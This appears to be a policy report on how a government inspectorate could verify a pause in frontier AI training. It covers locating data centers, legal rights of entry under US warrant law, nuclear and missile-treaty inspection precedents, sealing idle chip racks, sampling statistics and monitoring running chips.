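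The conclusion that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts rests on one open study, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) estimates that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a site under 10 megawatts can hold more computing each year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, estimates that a Google data center in Nebraska provides 199,000 H100-equivalents from 237 megawatts and projects 904,000 from 395 megawatts in 2028. At those ratios, 10 megawatts supports about 8,400 H100-equivalents now and would support almost 23,000 in 2028.

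The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, is more cautious. It finds ordinary commercial images poorly suited to discovering unknown data centers or following their operation. Clymer's result concerns a classifier's ability to recognise a data center in an image, which is easier than searching a whole country for one. Commercial images are better at showing construction. In April 2025, the Emirati company Khazna announced that the steel structures of a data center in Ajman were complete, but an image taken that month showed unfinished foundations. During a pause, an inspectorate could use the same method to catch a developer building undeclared capacity.

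Images give only a rough idea of a site's computing capacity. Epoch AI's method of counting cooling equipment put xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis at between 200 and 500 megawatts, when the published figure was 300. The gap between the low and high estimates is larger than the example site's entire load. Images also don't show who is using the chips. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind as the "speculative" user of the Omaha site, and 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes a warning from Epoch AI's website that even a perfect analysis of a building may not identify the user.

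Inspectors can also use utilities' records to find data centers, which draw power day and night while most commercial buildings use much less after dark. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. The estimate probably missed some even then, but it suggests a manageable list. The upper figure is slightly below the number of locations under IAEA safeguards in 2023, and any one country would have only a fraction of the data centers. Inspectors would also have to check cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills, whose loads are equally steady. Lowering the threshold to 1 megawatt would add hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, and at 100 kilowatts the United States has millions of comparable customers.

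A developer could keep a site out of the utility's records by generating its own power, but gas turbines are hard to hide. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary turbines, and photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 by April 2025. The case shows that permit records can be badly wrong and that overhead images can correct them. It is little evidence of how well a careful evader would do, because xAI had left the turbines in plain view.

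Sales records track chips rather than buildings, so they work for small sites too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has used public data to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has identified the facilities for only 15 percent of them. They expect that researchers could trace many of the rest and that about a million chips would remain unexplained. A million H100-equivalents in one network could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

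A government could do much better than the public figures, which do not come from invoices. Epoch AI bases its figures for the largest buyers on Nvidia's disclosures, analysts' estimates and capital spending. An inspectorate with legal powers could ask chip makers, server manufacturers and resellers for several years of sales records and compare the serial numbers with the developer's register. Scher and colleagues rate such tracking as very useful to domestic authorities for clusters of at least 1,000 H100-equivalents and somewhat useful for smaller ones. This tracking cannot follow chips once they are smuggled, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

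Ownership records alone would also miss much of the computing a developer uses. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of its computing, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The inspectorate therefore needs the developer's rental contracts as well as records of its purchases. Public estimates of use are newer than those of ownership, and Epoch AI published its first, covering five leading developers, in September 2026 (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*).

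Employees may know about a site that none of these records reveal. Technicians install the racks, electricians connect them, and engineers notice when a colleague's jobs run on machines not on the usual list. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, treats satellite images and public sources as supplements, but considers whistleblower programs able, if fully developed, to provide evidence of compliance on their own. It describes these programs as relatively simple and ready to use, though their effectiveness depends on how many people share the secret and how loyal they are. Smaller sites need fewer people, so this method also becomes less effective as sites shrink.

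Deliberate concealment makes this harder. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they consider one at the top of that range difficult to conceal. Their conclusion covers governments as well as companies. Companies have fewer means of concealment than governments, so the same facility should be easier to find under a domestic pause, but nobody has tested how much easier. They also point out that if every new chip goes straight into a monitored facility, the search for hidden facilities has to succeed only once, at the start.

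### The largest sites or every cluster

Under tiered coverage, the inspectorate watches large concentrations of chips closely and smaller ones lightly or not at all. Baker and colleagues' scheme covers only uses of thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out universities and small companies. Tiered coverage is attractive because an inspectorate can reach most of the hardware by dealing with a handful of companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

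That percentage is a poor way to judge coverage because, as Scher and colleagues argue, the risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, the unmonitored 29 percent comes to nearly 6 million, far more than any run in the table requires. A cut-off that applies to each building separately creates another gap. If inspectors watched only sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents, a developer could link ten sites of 9,000 and complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 32 days, provided the connections were good enough.

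Universal coverage, as in Article V, closes that gap but makes the list of sites far longer. The 2023 estimate is that 10,000 to 30,000 data centers worldwide are above 100 kilowatts, and a cluster of 16 H100s can be much smaller than that. Even then, some computing would not be covered. Eighteen clusters of 16 could reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days with chips that cost about $9 million in 2025. Reaching 10^26 would take about 1,800 clusters and $900 million. Article V forbids combining small clusters this way, but inspectors would have to detect it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, suggests that capping the memory of unmonitored clusters might be enough, and that internet providers could look for suspicious data transfers, although a competent adversary might disguise them. Barnett also expects governments to resist inspection of chips in military data centers, where a developer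 with access could train a model out of reach of civilian inspectors.

Better training methods gradually undermine both approaches. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the low end, a model that takes 145,000 H100-equivalents for 100 days now would take about 48,000 in a year and 16,000 a year later. At the high end, it would take 2,400 after one year, which is below the 10,000 at which satellites work well. During a pause of a few months the change may be small enough to ignore, but the inspectorate would have to lower its limit if the pause went on for years.

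Under a domestic pause that binds one developer, the inspectorate could cover every chip the developer owns, rents or has on order, whatever the size of the site, and require other companies to report only large clusters and large customers. It could then decide how often to visit each group of linked sites based on how quickly the group could finish a forbidden run. If the limit were 10^25 FLOP, a site with 2,900 H100-equivalents would need 100 days to reach it, and random monthly visits would have a 96 percent chance of at least one falling during the run. A site with 100,000 could reach the limit in less than three days and would need inspectors there all the time. This plan would be weakest against a second company that secretly trained for the developer on clusters just below the reporting size, because the inspectorate would depend on sales records and informants to detect it.

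## Obtaining a legal right of entry

Once the inspectorate has chosen its sites, it needs a legal right to enter them. In the United States, that right could come from a contract with the developer, a licence condition, a statute or a court order. A contract is probably quickest, but it lasts only as long as the developer cooperates. A compulsory pause needs a statute. The safest design would have a judge approve the inspection plan at the start, so that inspectors do not have to apply for a warrant while a suspected run is under way.

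### Four routes into a data center

| Route | Who could end the access | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The developer, by ending or breaking the agreement | Inspectors leave; the inspectorate can announce the refusal and sue |
| Licence condition | The regulator or legislature; the operator, by giving up the licence | Suspension or loss of the licence |
| Statute | The legislature, by repeal; a court, by striking it down | Penalties and an injunction |
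| Court order | The issuing court or a higher one | Proceedings for contempt of court |

If the developer broke the contract, the inspectorate could sue, but it would struggle to prove a financial loss, and a judgment might come after the pause had ended. The contract should therefore state what the developer must pay if it leaves early, for example by forfeiting a large deposit. If the developer rents its space or chips, the landlord or cloud company has to agree too.

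A licence gives the regulator more leverage. Kansas can suspend or revoke the licences of certain animal businesses if their owners refuse inspection, according to a case summary by the Animal Legal & Historical Center. For a data center, that threat may not be credible, since a regulator would hesitate to cut off millions of customers because inspectors were kept out of one room. The regulator should therefore also be able to order the operator to switch off only the racks that inspectors could not see.

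### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches of businesses as well as homes. The Supreme Court set the rule for ordinary workplaces in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). In 1975, a federal safety inspector asked to see the working areas of an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm that his agency had selected for inspection without receiving a complaint. The owner, Bill Barlow, asked for a warrant, but the inspector had none. Although the safety statute allowed inspections without a warrant, the Court held that the Fourth Amendment required one if the owner did not consent.

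An administrative warrant is easier to obtain than a criminal search warrant. The government only has to show that it chose the site under reasonable, neutral standards, even if it does not suspect a violation. A published rule that every site above a certain size gets random monthly visits should meet that test. A judge can grant the warrant *ex parte*, after hearing only the government, so that inspectors can return unannounced.

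Delay is the bigger risk. The government obtained its first court order 110 days after Barlow turned the inspector away, and he refused to obey it. In 110 days, the example site could perform almost 10^27 FLOP if the operator used all of it for training. Judges can act much faster, but an AI inspectorate should have its warrant ready before anyone refuses entry.

It should also keep routine inspections separate from criminal investigations. Inside Privacy's *US District Court for the Southern District of Texas Denies Use of Administrative Inspection Warrant* reports that in May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue an administrative warrant for a workplace immigration raid. The court would not let the government proceed with a weaker justification than a criminal warrant requires. If breaking the pause were a crime, inspectors who already suspected a particular operator might face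 the same objection.

The main exception covers "closely regulated" industries, which the government supervises so heavily that anyone who enters them must expect inspections. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year, without a warrant or advance notice. Mines that give off explosive gases get visits at irregular intervals of 5, 10 or 15 days. The Court accepted Congress's reasoning that owners with advance warning could easily hide hazards. It also noted that inspectors could not force their way in. If an owner refused entry, the government had to ask a court for an injunction, and the owner could object or seek protection for trade secrets at the hearing.

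In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about an automobile junkyard, the Supreme Court set three conditions for warrantless inspections of a closely regulated business. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and the inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme. The statute must also provide an adequate substitute for a warrant by telling owners what to expect and limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

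In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court then read the exception for closely regulated industries narrowly. A city ordinance let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand and arrest on the spot any owner who refused. The Court struck it down by five votes to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. It rejected the city's claim that hotels were closely regulated. In 45 years, it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and automobile junkyards.

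### Whether AI data centers would qualify

The first argument for adding AI data centers to the four recognised industries is the danger they pose. The majority in *Patel* distinguished hotels from those industries partly because nothing inherent in running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public. To argue that AI data centers do pose such a risk, a legislature could cite the Hugging Face break-in and developers' own warnings about their technology. The industry's newness need not prevent its inclusion, because the Court said in *Dewey* that it would be absurd if a new and hazardous industry such as nuclear power could never face warrantless inspection. Surprise inspections matter at least as much in a data center as in a mine, because an operator can hide a run within minutes.

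Lower courts have also applied the exception for closely regulated businesses more broadly than the Supreme Court has. Justice Antonin Scalia's dissent in *Patel* listed pharmacies, nursing homes, barbershops and rabbit dealers among the businesses that lower courts had placed in this category. He thought the exception depended on what people entering a trade could expect, not on how dangerous the trade was.

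The argument against treating data centers as closely regulated is that most of their computers may be doing ordinary work for customers who have nothing to do with frontier training. The majority's point about hotels, that almost any business premises can serve a bad purpose, applies well to data centers. General licences, taxes and health rules did not make hotels closely regulated. If they did, the Court observed, citing a brief from Google among others, it would be hard to think of a business that would not qualify. *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required for most government inspection programs* (Little) describes the decision as apparently restricting the exception.

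Even a specific licensing law may not settle whether a business is closely regulated. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, sent the Kansas animal case back to a lower court to decide that question about the licensed business. Business groups would fight any expansion of the exception for closely regulated businesses. In its *Wheely USA Inc. v. New York* brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that a district court read the exception too broadly and that each search needs a clear connection to the government's interest.

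AI data centers would probably not qualify under the law as it stands. Their chances would improve if Congress licensed large AI clusters specifically, required operators to keep chip registers, and set the frequency of inspections. The junkyard law in *Burger* had similar elements, including a "police book" in which owners recorded the vehicles and parts they acquired and sold. The case for qualifying would be much weaker if the statute only authorized inspections.

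Permanent monitoring adds another difficulty, because the mine and junkyard inspectors left after each visit. The issue has arisen in Maine, which requires lobstermen to carry GPS devices that track their boats around the clock. A petition to the Supreme Court challenges this requirement as an unreasonable search. *Thompson v. Wilson* (Milito, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a brief for two advocacy groups, supports the challenge. The petition treats the device as a trespass on private property, and a data center operator could make the same argument about a government meter bolted to its power supply.

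A pause statute could avoid relying on the exception by giving the operator a hearing before inspectors move in, at which a judge would approve the places, instruments and length of stay. The operator would get the review that *Patel* requires, and inspectors could still make surprise checks, because later checks would need no new permission. *Patel* also allows officers to guard a hotel register until the hearing if they reasonably suspect tampering. By analogy, the inspectorate could ask to seal idle racks and preserve job logs while the judge considered the plan. Racks that serve customers are harder to seal, so the hearing should take place within days.

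### A model clause from nuclear regulation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already has a rule for inspectors who work permanently at private sites. Under 10 CFR 50.70, reproduced by FindLaw, a reactor's licence holder must let the NRC inspect its records, premises, activities and licensed materials. It must also provide a rent-free office for the NRC's exclusive use, with heating, lighting and cleaning. The suggested size is 250 square feet, about 23 square meters, for a site with one reactor. Nobody outside the office should be able to see or overhear the inspector at work, and the NRC supplies its own furniture and communication equipment.

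The access clause is the most useful part for AI. After an identity check, a resident inspector gets "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the plant's security, radiation and safety controls. The NRC added the comparison with employees after commenters on a draft suggested it. At reactors, staff also may not tell others that an inspector has arrived or is present unless the inspector asks them to.

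An AI law could not simply copy the phrase about regular employees, because employees differ in what they can access. A technician who replaces chips may enter every hall but have no access to the job logs, while a researcher may see the logs and never visit the building. The law should give inspectors the technician's physical access and a separate right to specified records. It also has to grant these rights expressly, because the Court held in *Barlow's* that letting employees into a work area does not open it to government agents.

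### What an AI access law would have to name

| Term | Reactor rule | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Premises related to the licence | Chip halls, electrical and network rooms, loading docks, repair areas and spare-parts stores |
| Hours | Whenever regular employees have access | All hours, every day |
| Notice | None; staff may not announce the inspector | None; the ban also covers automatic alerts |
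| Records | Records related to the licence | Chip register, repairs and shipments, job logs, power readings, network plans |
| Instruments | None named | Seals, cameras, power meters and traffic counters, with limits on what each records |
| Penalties | Not in this rule | Daily fines, shutdown of unseen racks, a court order for entry |

The law should list the developer's other buildings among the places inspectors may enter, and provide a quick way to add sites they discover later. Otherwise, the operator could move chips to an address the law does not cover.

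The law's wording on hours and notice has to account for how quickly an operator can use software to hide a training run. Kansas requires its animal businesses to make their premises available within 30 minutes of an inspector's arrival. In a data center, that would be enough time to save a training job and load customer work. Even if the guards tell no one, an electronic badge system could automatically alert an engineer when an inspector opens a door. The law should forbid sending such alerts to anyone outside the small security team that needs them.

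The law should cover instruments in a separate clause because a meter or camera keeps collecting information when no inspector is present. The clause should specify who owns each device, who can read its data and how long the inspectorate may keep the data. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans, 2018) describes companies such as Uber and Airbnb passing increasing amounts of data about individuals to governments in the name of regulation. A device that copied a data center's traffic could collect customers' private conversations with AI models, while one that only measured the volume of traffic between racks would collect far less information. The same statute should include the confidentiality rules for inspectors.

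Penalties should reflect the value of the computing. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, the example site's capacity is worth about $500,000 an hour, so a developer could earn back a $1 million fine in two hours. Daily fines and the power to shut down racks that inspectors were not allowed to see would be harder to treat as a business expense. The statute must also specify what inspectors may do if they are refused entry. In a 1970 case about a liquor caterer, the Supreme Court ruled against a search because the law punished refusal but did not authorise entry without a warrant.

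### Existing laws and current proposals

The main AI laws give outsiders information about developers or access to their models, but little access to their buildings. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but it gives nobody a right to enter a data center. New York's RAISE Act relies on similar duties, which do not in themselves create a right of entry. Illinois law may not follow the same pattern, so drafters would need to check it separately.

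The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, including through their source code. These powers do not include entry to the data center. National authorities that supervise high-risk AI systems can enter business premises under the EU's general rules on product checks, but they do so to check products on the market, not to find out whether a new model is in training.

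US Senator Mark Warner proposed in July 2026 that the government should get access to frontier models before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes this as the first federal mandate of its kind and notes that Warner also wants tax, disclosure and enforcement rules for data centers. Disclosure could help an inspectorate compile its list of sites, but inspectors would still need an express right of entry. IFP, the think tank that published Fist, Khan and colleagues' work, does not include a right of entry among its 23 headline recommendations either. One is to build a fully verifiable data center, which could at least show what access inspectors need.

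AI Futures Project's domestic plan comes closer to an inspector's job. Its simplest option is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by requiring companies to use their computing only to serve outside customers and leave the rest idle. The group says that under this rule companies could still generate training data for later use, and their engineers could keep making inference more efficient.

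The government could later replace the halt with a fixed division of computing, for example at least 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. The company would have to publish the results of that research and most of its code. Alternatively, the government could let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. In the long term, the group would prefer a limit on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by independent assessors.

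At the example site, the fixed division would assign 980 racks to customers and 350 to safety research, leaving 70 for other work. Auditors would need job records to tell these groups apart. The plan would give them the same access as a privileged employee, which would let them read the company's records. They would also have to visit the building to confirm that the records covered every rack.

The plan mentions embedding auditors in companies and tapping networks, but it does not set out a right to enter data centers. It considers companies unlikely to tamper physically with their own hardware, and suggests that strong whistleblower protections and harsh penalties might be enough to verify the division of computing. It also acknowledges that creating an agency with the power to compel audits may take an act of Congress. The government might therefore be able to require pacing almost immediately,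 as the plan claims, but still need developers' consent to inspect their compliance.

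## Counting the chips and sealing the idle ones

Once inspectors can enter, they need a baseline inventory, a verified list of the site's chips and rooms against which they will judge every later change. At the example site, where the developer idles 400 of the 1,400 racks, this might take three or four weeks. Inspectors cannot leave the idle racks unlocked for that long, because those racks could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in four days. So on the first day, before the counting starts, the operator should switch the idle racks off, and inspectors should put temporary locks on the breakers, the switches that cut power to each row.

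### The operator's declaration

The operator gives inspectors a register of every chip's serial number, position and status (idle, running, spare or awaiting repair). The operator also provides drawings of the building, its power and cooling systems and its network cables, and a list of expected deliveries. From then on, technicians need the inspectors' agreement to move hardware. Otherwise, an operator that had sent chips to a secret site could hide the shortfall by moving the same trays from one hall to the next overnight so that inspectors counted them twice.

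Inspectors compare the register with invoices from the manufacturer and resellers. Suppose the invoices show 102,400 chips delivered, while the register lists 100,800 in racks, 900 spares and 268 returned for repair. The other 432 are unaccounted for. They would fill six racks, which could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

The electricity supplier's records would not reveal a gap that small, but they can reveal larger ones. If the site drew 250 megawatts at its peak before the pause and the declared racks account for only 220, about 190 racks may be missing from the register.

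Inspectors walk through the building to look for undeclared rooms. Six racks draw 780 kilowatts, so a hidden room for them would need thick power cables and a way to remove the heat. Inspectors follow every feeder from the substation to its last panel, trace the main coolant pipes the same way, and measure each room to compare it with the drawings. If a wall is three meters from its position in the drawings, they should ask why.

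### How many racks to open

Inspectors can count 1,400 racks in a few hours by walking the aisles, but looking inside them takes much longer. Each rack in this format has 18 trays with four chips each. If a two-person team needs half an hour to check one rack, four teams would need 22 working days for the whole site. Scher and Thiergart suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors look for a random sample of the expected chips instead.

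The right sample size depends on how many racks the operator might have altered, for example by removing chips or adding a hidden cable. Let N be the number of racks, d the number altered and n the number that inspectors check. Any particular altered rack has a chance of 1 − n/N of staying outside the sample, so the chance that all d stay outside is roughly (1 − n/N)^d. If inspectors will accept a chance β of missing them all, they set this expression equal to β and solve for n:

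n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Suppose the operator has altered 14 racks, or 1 percent of the site, and inspectors want a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Then β is 0.05, and 0.05^(1/14) is about 0.807. The sample is 1,400 × (1 − 0.807), or about 270 racks, which four teams could check in just over four days.

| Altered racks | Time for them to reach 10^24 FLOP | Checks for a 95% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
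|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 161 days | 1,330 | 1,386 |
| 6 | 27 days | 550 | 750 |
| 14 | 11 days | 270 | 392 |
| 70 | 2 days | 59 | 89 |

Sampling saves a lot of work if the inspectorate only needs to detect large alterations. To detect changes to as few as six racks, inspectors must sample 40 percent of the site, and to detect a change to just one, they would have to open nearly every rack.

The formula holds only if inspectors recognise every altered rack they check. If they recognise an altered rack only half the time, they need about 540 checks instead of 270. If they recognise one only a tenth of the time, even opening all 1,400 racks gives them a 77 percent chance of finding at least one of the 14. Labels are easy to copy, so a rack with the right stickers might contain broken or weaker chips. Before sealing a rack in the sample, inspectors should have the operator start it, read each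 chip's serial number electronically, and run a short calculation whose normal speed they know.

An H100 also contains a private key, a secret number it can use to prove its identity, but Scher and Thiergart say it is unclear how well the chip protects the key. The sample must also be unpredictable, so inspectors should draw the rack numbers on the spot, after the operator has stopped moving hardware.

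### Proving that a rack is off and stays off

A chip without power cannot contribute to a training run. Scher and Thiergart mention shutdown only briefly, as a measure for emergencies and transitions, because idle chips could be doing valuable work. But shutdown is the easiest state to verify for the part of a site that the developer has agreed to idle. Baker and colleagues list power sensors and tamper-proof server enclosures among the equipment that still has to be developed or identified for checking what running chips do. An idle row needs only an ordinary meter, because a rack that starts up adds about 130 kilowatts to a reading that should be close to zero.

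Sealing the idle racks works only if they have their own power supply. The operator should idle whole rows, so that no meter covers both idle and running machines. Racks often have two supplies in case one fails, and the operator has to open the breakers on both. If a rack keeps running afterwards, it has a third supply that the drawings don't show. Inspectors then test for voltage at the racks, lock the breakers in the off position and seal the locks. Lights, fire detectors and any coolant pumps that must keep running go on separate circuits.

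Each row needs its own meter. The 400 racks would draw 52 megawatts at full load, and a meter built for that much power may be inaccurate near zero. A single rack makes up only 0.25 percent of that meter's range, but 5 percent of the range of a meter for a row of 20 racks.

The operator also unplugs the optical cables that join the idle racks to the rest of the network, and inspectors seal the panels where the cables end. If someone restored power, each rack would have to work alone and would need about 160 days to reach 10^24 FLOP.

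Cameras would detect someone running a temporary cable from the next row to bypass both the breaker and the meter, which seals and meters would not. With the 400 racks in 20 rows, two cameras per aisle come to about 40. Sealing two breakers and one network panel per row takes 60 seals, and an inspector can examine all of them in a day. The cameras and meters should have separate power supplies and data links, so that one fault does not interrupt both records.

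### Powering down, disconnecting or removing the chips

The operator could go further and dismantle the idle racks. The times below are planning estimates for 400 racks, and a trial on a few rows would quickly improve them.

| Method | What a cheater would have to do | Preparation | Time to restart after the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power down without seals | Send a command or flip a switch | Hours | Hours |
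| Power down and seal the breakers | Break the seals or bring in another supply | A few days | One or two days |
| Also disconnect power and network cables | Reconnect and test the cables in view of cameras | One to two weeks | One to two weeks |
| Remove the chip trays to a sealed store | Break into the store and reinstall the trays | About six weeks | About six weeks |

Removal takes so long because 400 racks hold 7,200 trays. If two people need 20 minutes to take out a tray, pack it and record its serial numbers, ten such pairs need 30 working days. They might also damage any tray they handle.

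The developer loses the use of the chips under all four methods. At the assumed rent of $2 an hour per H100-equivalent, the 400 racks would rent for about $3.5 million a day. The methods differ mainly in what happens after the pause. If the trays go back at a steady rate over six weeks, the average rack is out of use for three extra weeks, which costs about $73 million across all 400 racks.

Removal is hard to justify for a pause of a month or two, when sealed breakers and unplugged network cables are the better choice. A year's pause already costs the developer about $1.3 billion in lost use of these racks, and removal adds less than 6 percent to that. It also gives the inspectorate much more warning, because a cheater who broke into the store would need weeks to refit the racks before starting the four-day run.

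### The gates at Magna and Votkinsk

The seals on the idle racks do not stop the operator from removing other chips from the building or bringing in undeclared ones. Portal monitoring addresses this by having inspectors check whatever passes through a few controlled gates. The United States and the Soviet Union used it at two missile plants under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned their ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range.

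From July 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union could each keep up to 30 inspectors at one plant in the other country, day and night, for up to 13 years. According to *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, the first 24 Americans went to Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city about 1,000 kilometers from Moscow, while 21 Soviet inspectors went to a rocket-motor plant at Magna, Utah. Both teams could watch the gates and patrol the fence but could not enter the plant.

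The Americans faced a problem much like that of a partial pause. Votkinsk had assembled the SS-20 missile, which the treaty banned, and still assembled the SS-25, which it allowed. The first stages looked alike, and both missiles left in similar canisters on similar railcars. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 meters long and the SS-25's was 3.07, so the Americans planned to X-ray the railcars and measure the stage inside. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened and look inside.

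The treaty left much of the plants' work hidden from inspectors. A *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, which the two governments signed in December 1989, set the minimum size at which a vehicle had to be open to view. At Votkinsk, the railcar or cargo section had to be at least 14 meters long. At Magna, where the banned rocket stages were smaller, the vehicle had to have room for cargo 3.25 meters long and 1.02 meters in diameter. If the Soviets wanted an X-ray machine at Magna, they first had to show that it was designed not to image missile parts that both sides had agreed to exclude. Inspectors on patrol could check only whether the fence was intact and whether anyone had moved objects over or through it.

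A few people can watch a gate. At first, a duty officer and three inspectors covered each shift at Votkinsk, according to *Initial Inspections at Votkinsk*, part of the same history. They worked in pairs and patrolled a 4.7-kilometer perimeter. At the end of each month, the Americans compiled their measurements in a report with two originals, one for each government.

The X-ray machine caused the most serious dispute. In March 1990, 21 months after the treaty took effect, the Americans considered it ready, but the Soviets still objected to its operating and safety procedures. A railcar waited under American observation for eight days. The Soviets then sent it and two others away without an X-ray, and the US secretary of state protested. The Americans had to rely on manual inspection and a look inside one canister until experts from both countries settled the procedures later that month. If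 a pause lasted only a few months, a delay like this could last longer than the pause. The inspectorate and the operator should therefore test and approve the instruments in advance and agree on which manual checks inspectors may make if an instrument is not ready.

INF monitoring ended in May 2001, but American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk under START, a 1991 treaty on long-range missiles. They could no longer X-ray the missiles, according to DTRA's *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a 2007 fact sheet from the American agency that ran the inspections. Instead, they could record each missile's unique identifier. The US State Department's *Procedures for Continuous Monitoring* required the host to declare large items at least 30 minutes before they reached the gate. Both rules would suit a data center, where the chips already have serial numbers.

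### Deliveries, repairs and disposal

Data center inspectors would have to check what enters as well as what leaves. The missile inspectors focused on what left the plant, but a delivery of undeclared chips would add computing capacity that no one had counted. Chips are also much smaller than missiles. A tray of four chips fits in a car, so a size limit measured in meters would not catch it.

Inspectors still don't need to search every pocket, because someone who took out one tray a day would need 252 days to empty 14 racks. They would only need to check vehicles, pallets and any container that could hold a tray, and could let staff with ordinary bags pass. Most large sites already control their entrances, so the operator would mainly have to close extra doors and send all hardware through one loading dock.

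The operator declares the chips' serial numbers before each delivery, and inspectors compare them with the manufacturer's shipping list and the labels in the crate. The inspectors add the chips to the register and watch technicians install them. New chips that have no permitted use under the pause go straight into a sealed store.

Repairs are harder to track because technicians may replace a whole tray of four chips when only one has failed. An operator could build up a hidden stock of working chips by sending "broken" trays to a complicit repair shop. Inspectors should therefore seal the crate and have the manufacturer confirm which chips arrived and what was wrong with them. Until the manufacturer does so, the chips still count toward the developer's total. For disposal, an inspector records the serial numbers and watches the chips being shredded.

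Portal monitoring would also let an operator keep inspectors out of its halls, as the missile plants did. Inspectors at the gate could keep an accurate count of the chips, but they would learn nothing about what the running chips are computing.

### What is ready, and what remote checks add

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of these measures and estimate how long each would take to develop.

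| Measure | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors check the number and identity of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Perimeter and portal monitoring | High | Under 2 years |
| Video surveillance and tamper-evident seals or packaging on chips | High | 1–5 years |
| Remote location checks using timed signals | High | 2–4 years |

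The ratings are rough. They assume strong political support for verification and an adversary with the resources of a major state, so a domestic inspectorate might manage with simpler equipment. Scher and Thiergart think the fences and cameras data centers already have are probably sufficient for portal monitoring if inspectors can also watch the camera feeds. Inside the halls, they expect inspectors to point their own cameras at the chips to catch anyone swapping hardware or changing the network links. Scher and Thiergart estimate one to five years for seals and video, but that category may also include chips that report tampering remotely. Locks, seals and cameras for 20 rows of switched-off racks should take much less time.

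Remote location checks were in limited use by late 2026. A trusted server sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 100 kilometers away, and several servers can narrow down its position. However, a cheater who extracted the chip's private key could have a nearby machine answer in its place.

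On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence. It has not given a start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about as many as the example site alone holds, and that no outside party has checked that figure. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology says timing-based location checks of this kind are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, which is too coarse to distinguish neighbouring data centers. The checks also cannot show who is using a chip.

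An American inspectorate could use the method to confirm that a chip sent for repair had reached another city, or to screen small sites between visits. Inspectors could not use it to check that sealed chips were still in their racks, because a chip without power cannot reply. But if a sealed chip did reply, they would know at once that somebody had switched it on.

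## Checking what the running chips are doing

An inspector who walks past one of the 1,000 racks still serving customers learns almost nothing about its work. Training and inference use the same chips for the same kind of arithmetic, with the same lights, pumps and cables. Any list of jobs on a wall screen comes from the operator's own software. Inspectors therefore need instruments that the operator does not control, and a way to check the operator's records against the instruments' readings.

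According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must confirm both that the chips did the work the operator declared and that they did no large amount of other work. A cheater will attack whichever check is easier to beat, so the scheme is only about as strong as the weaker check. They propose six layers of verification and think that any of them, if fully developed, could be sufficient on its own.

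| Layer | What inspectors would use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of each chip's work | Existing chips probably have flaws that nobody can repair |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | The strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors outside the chips | Power readings, plus logged work re-run on a trusted machine | Imprecise, with some methods of analysis still missing |
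| Whistleblower programs | Reports from employees | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
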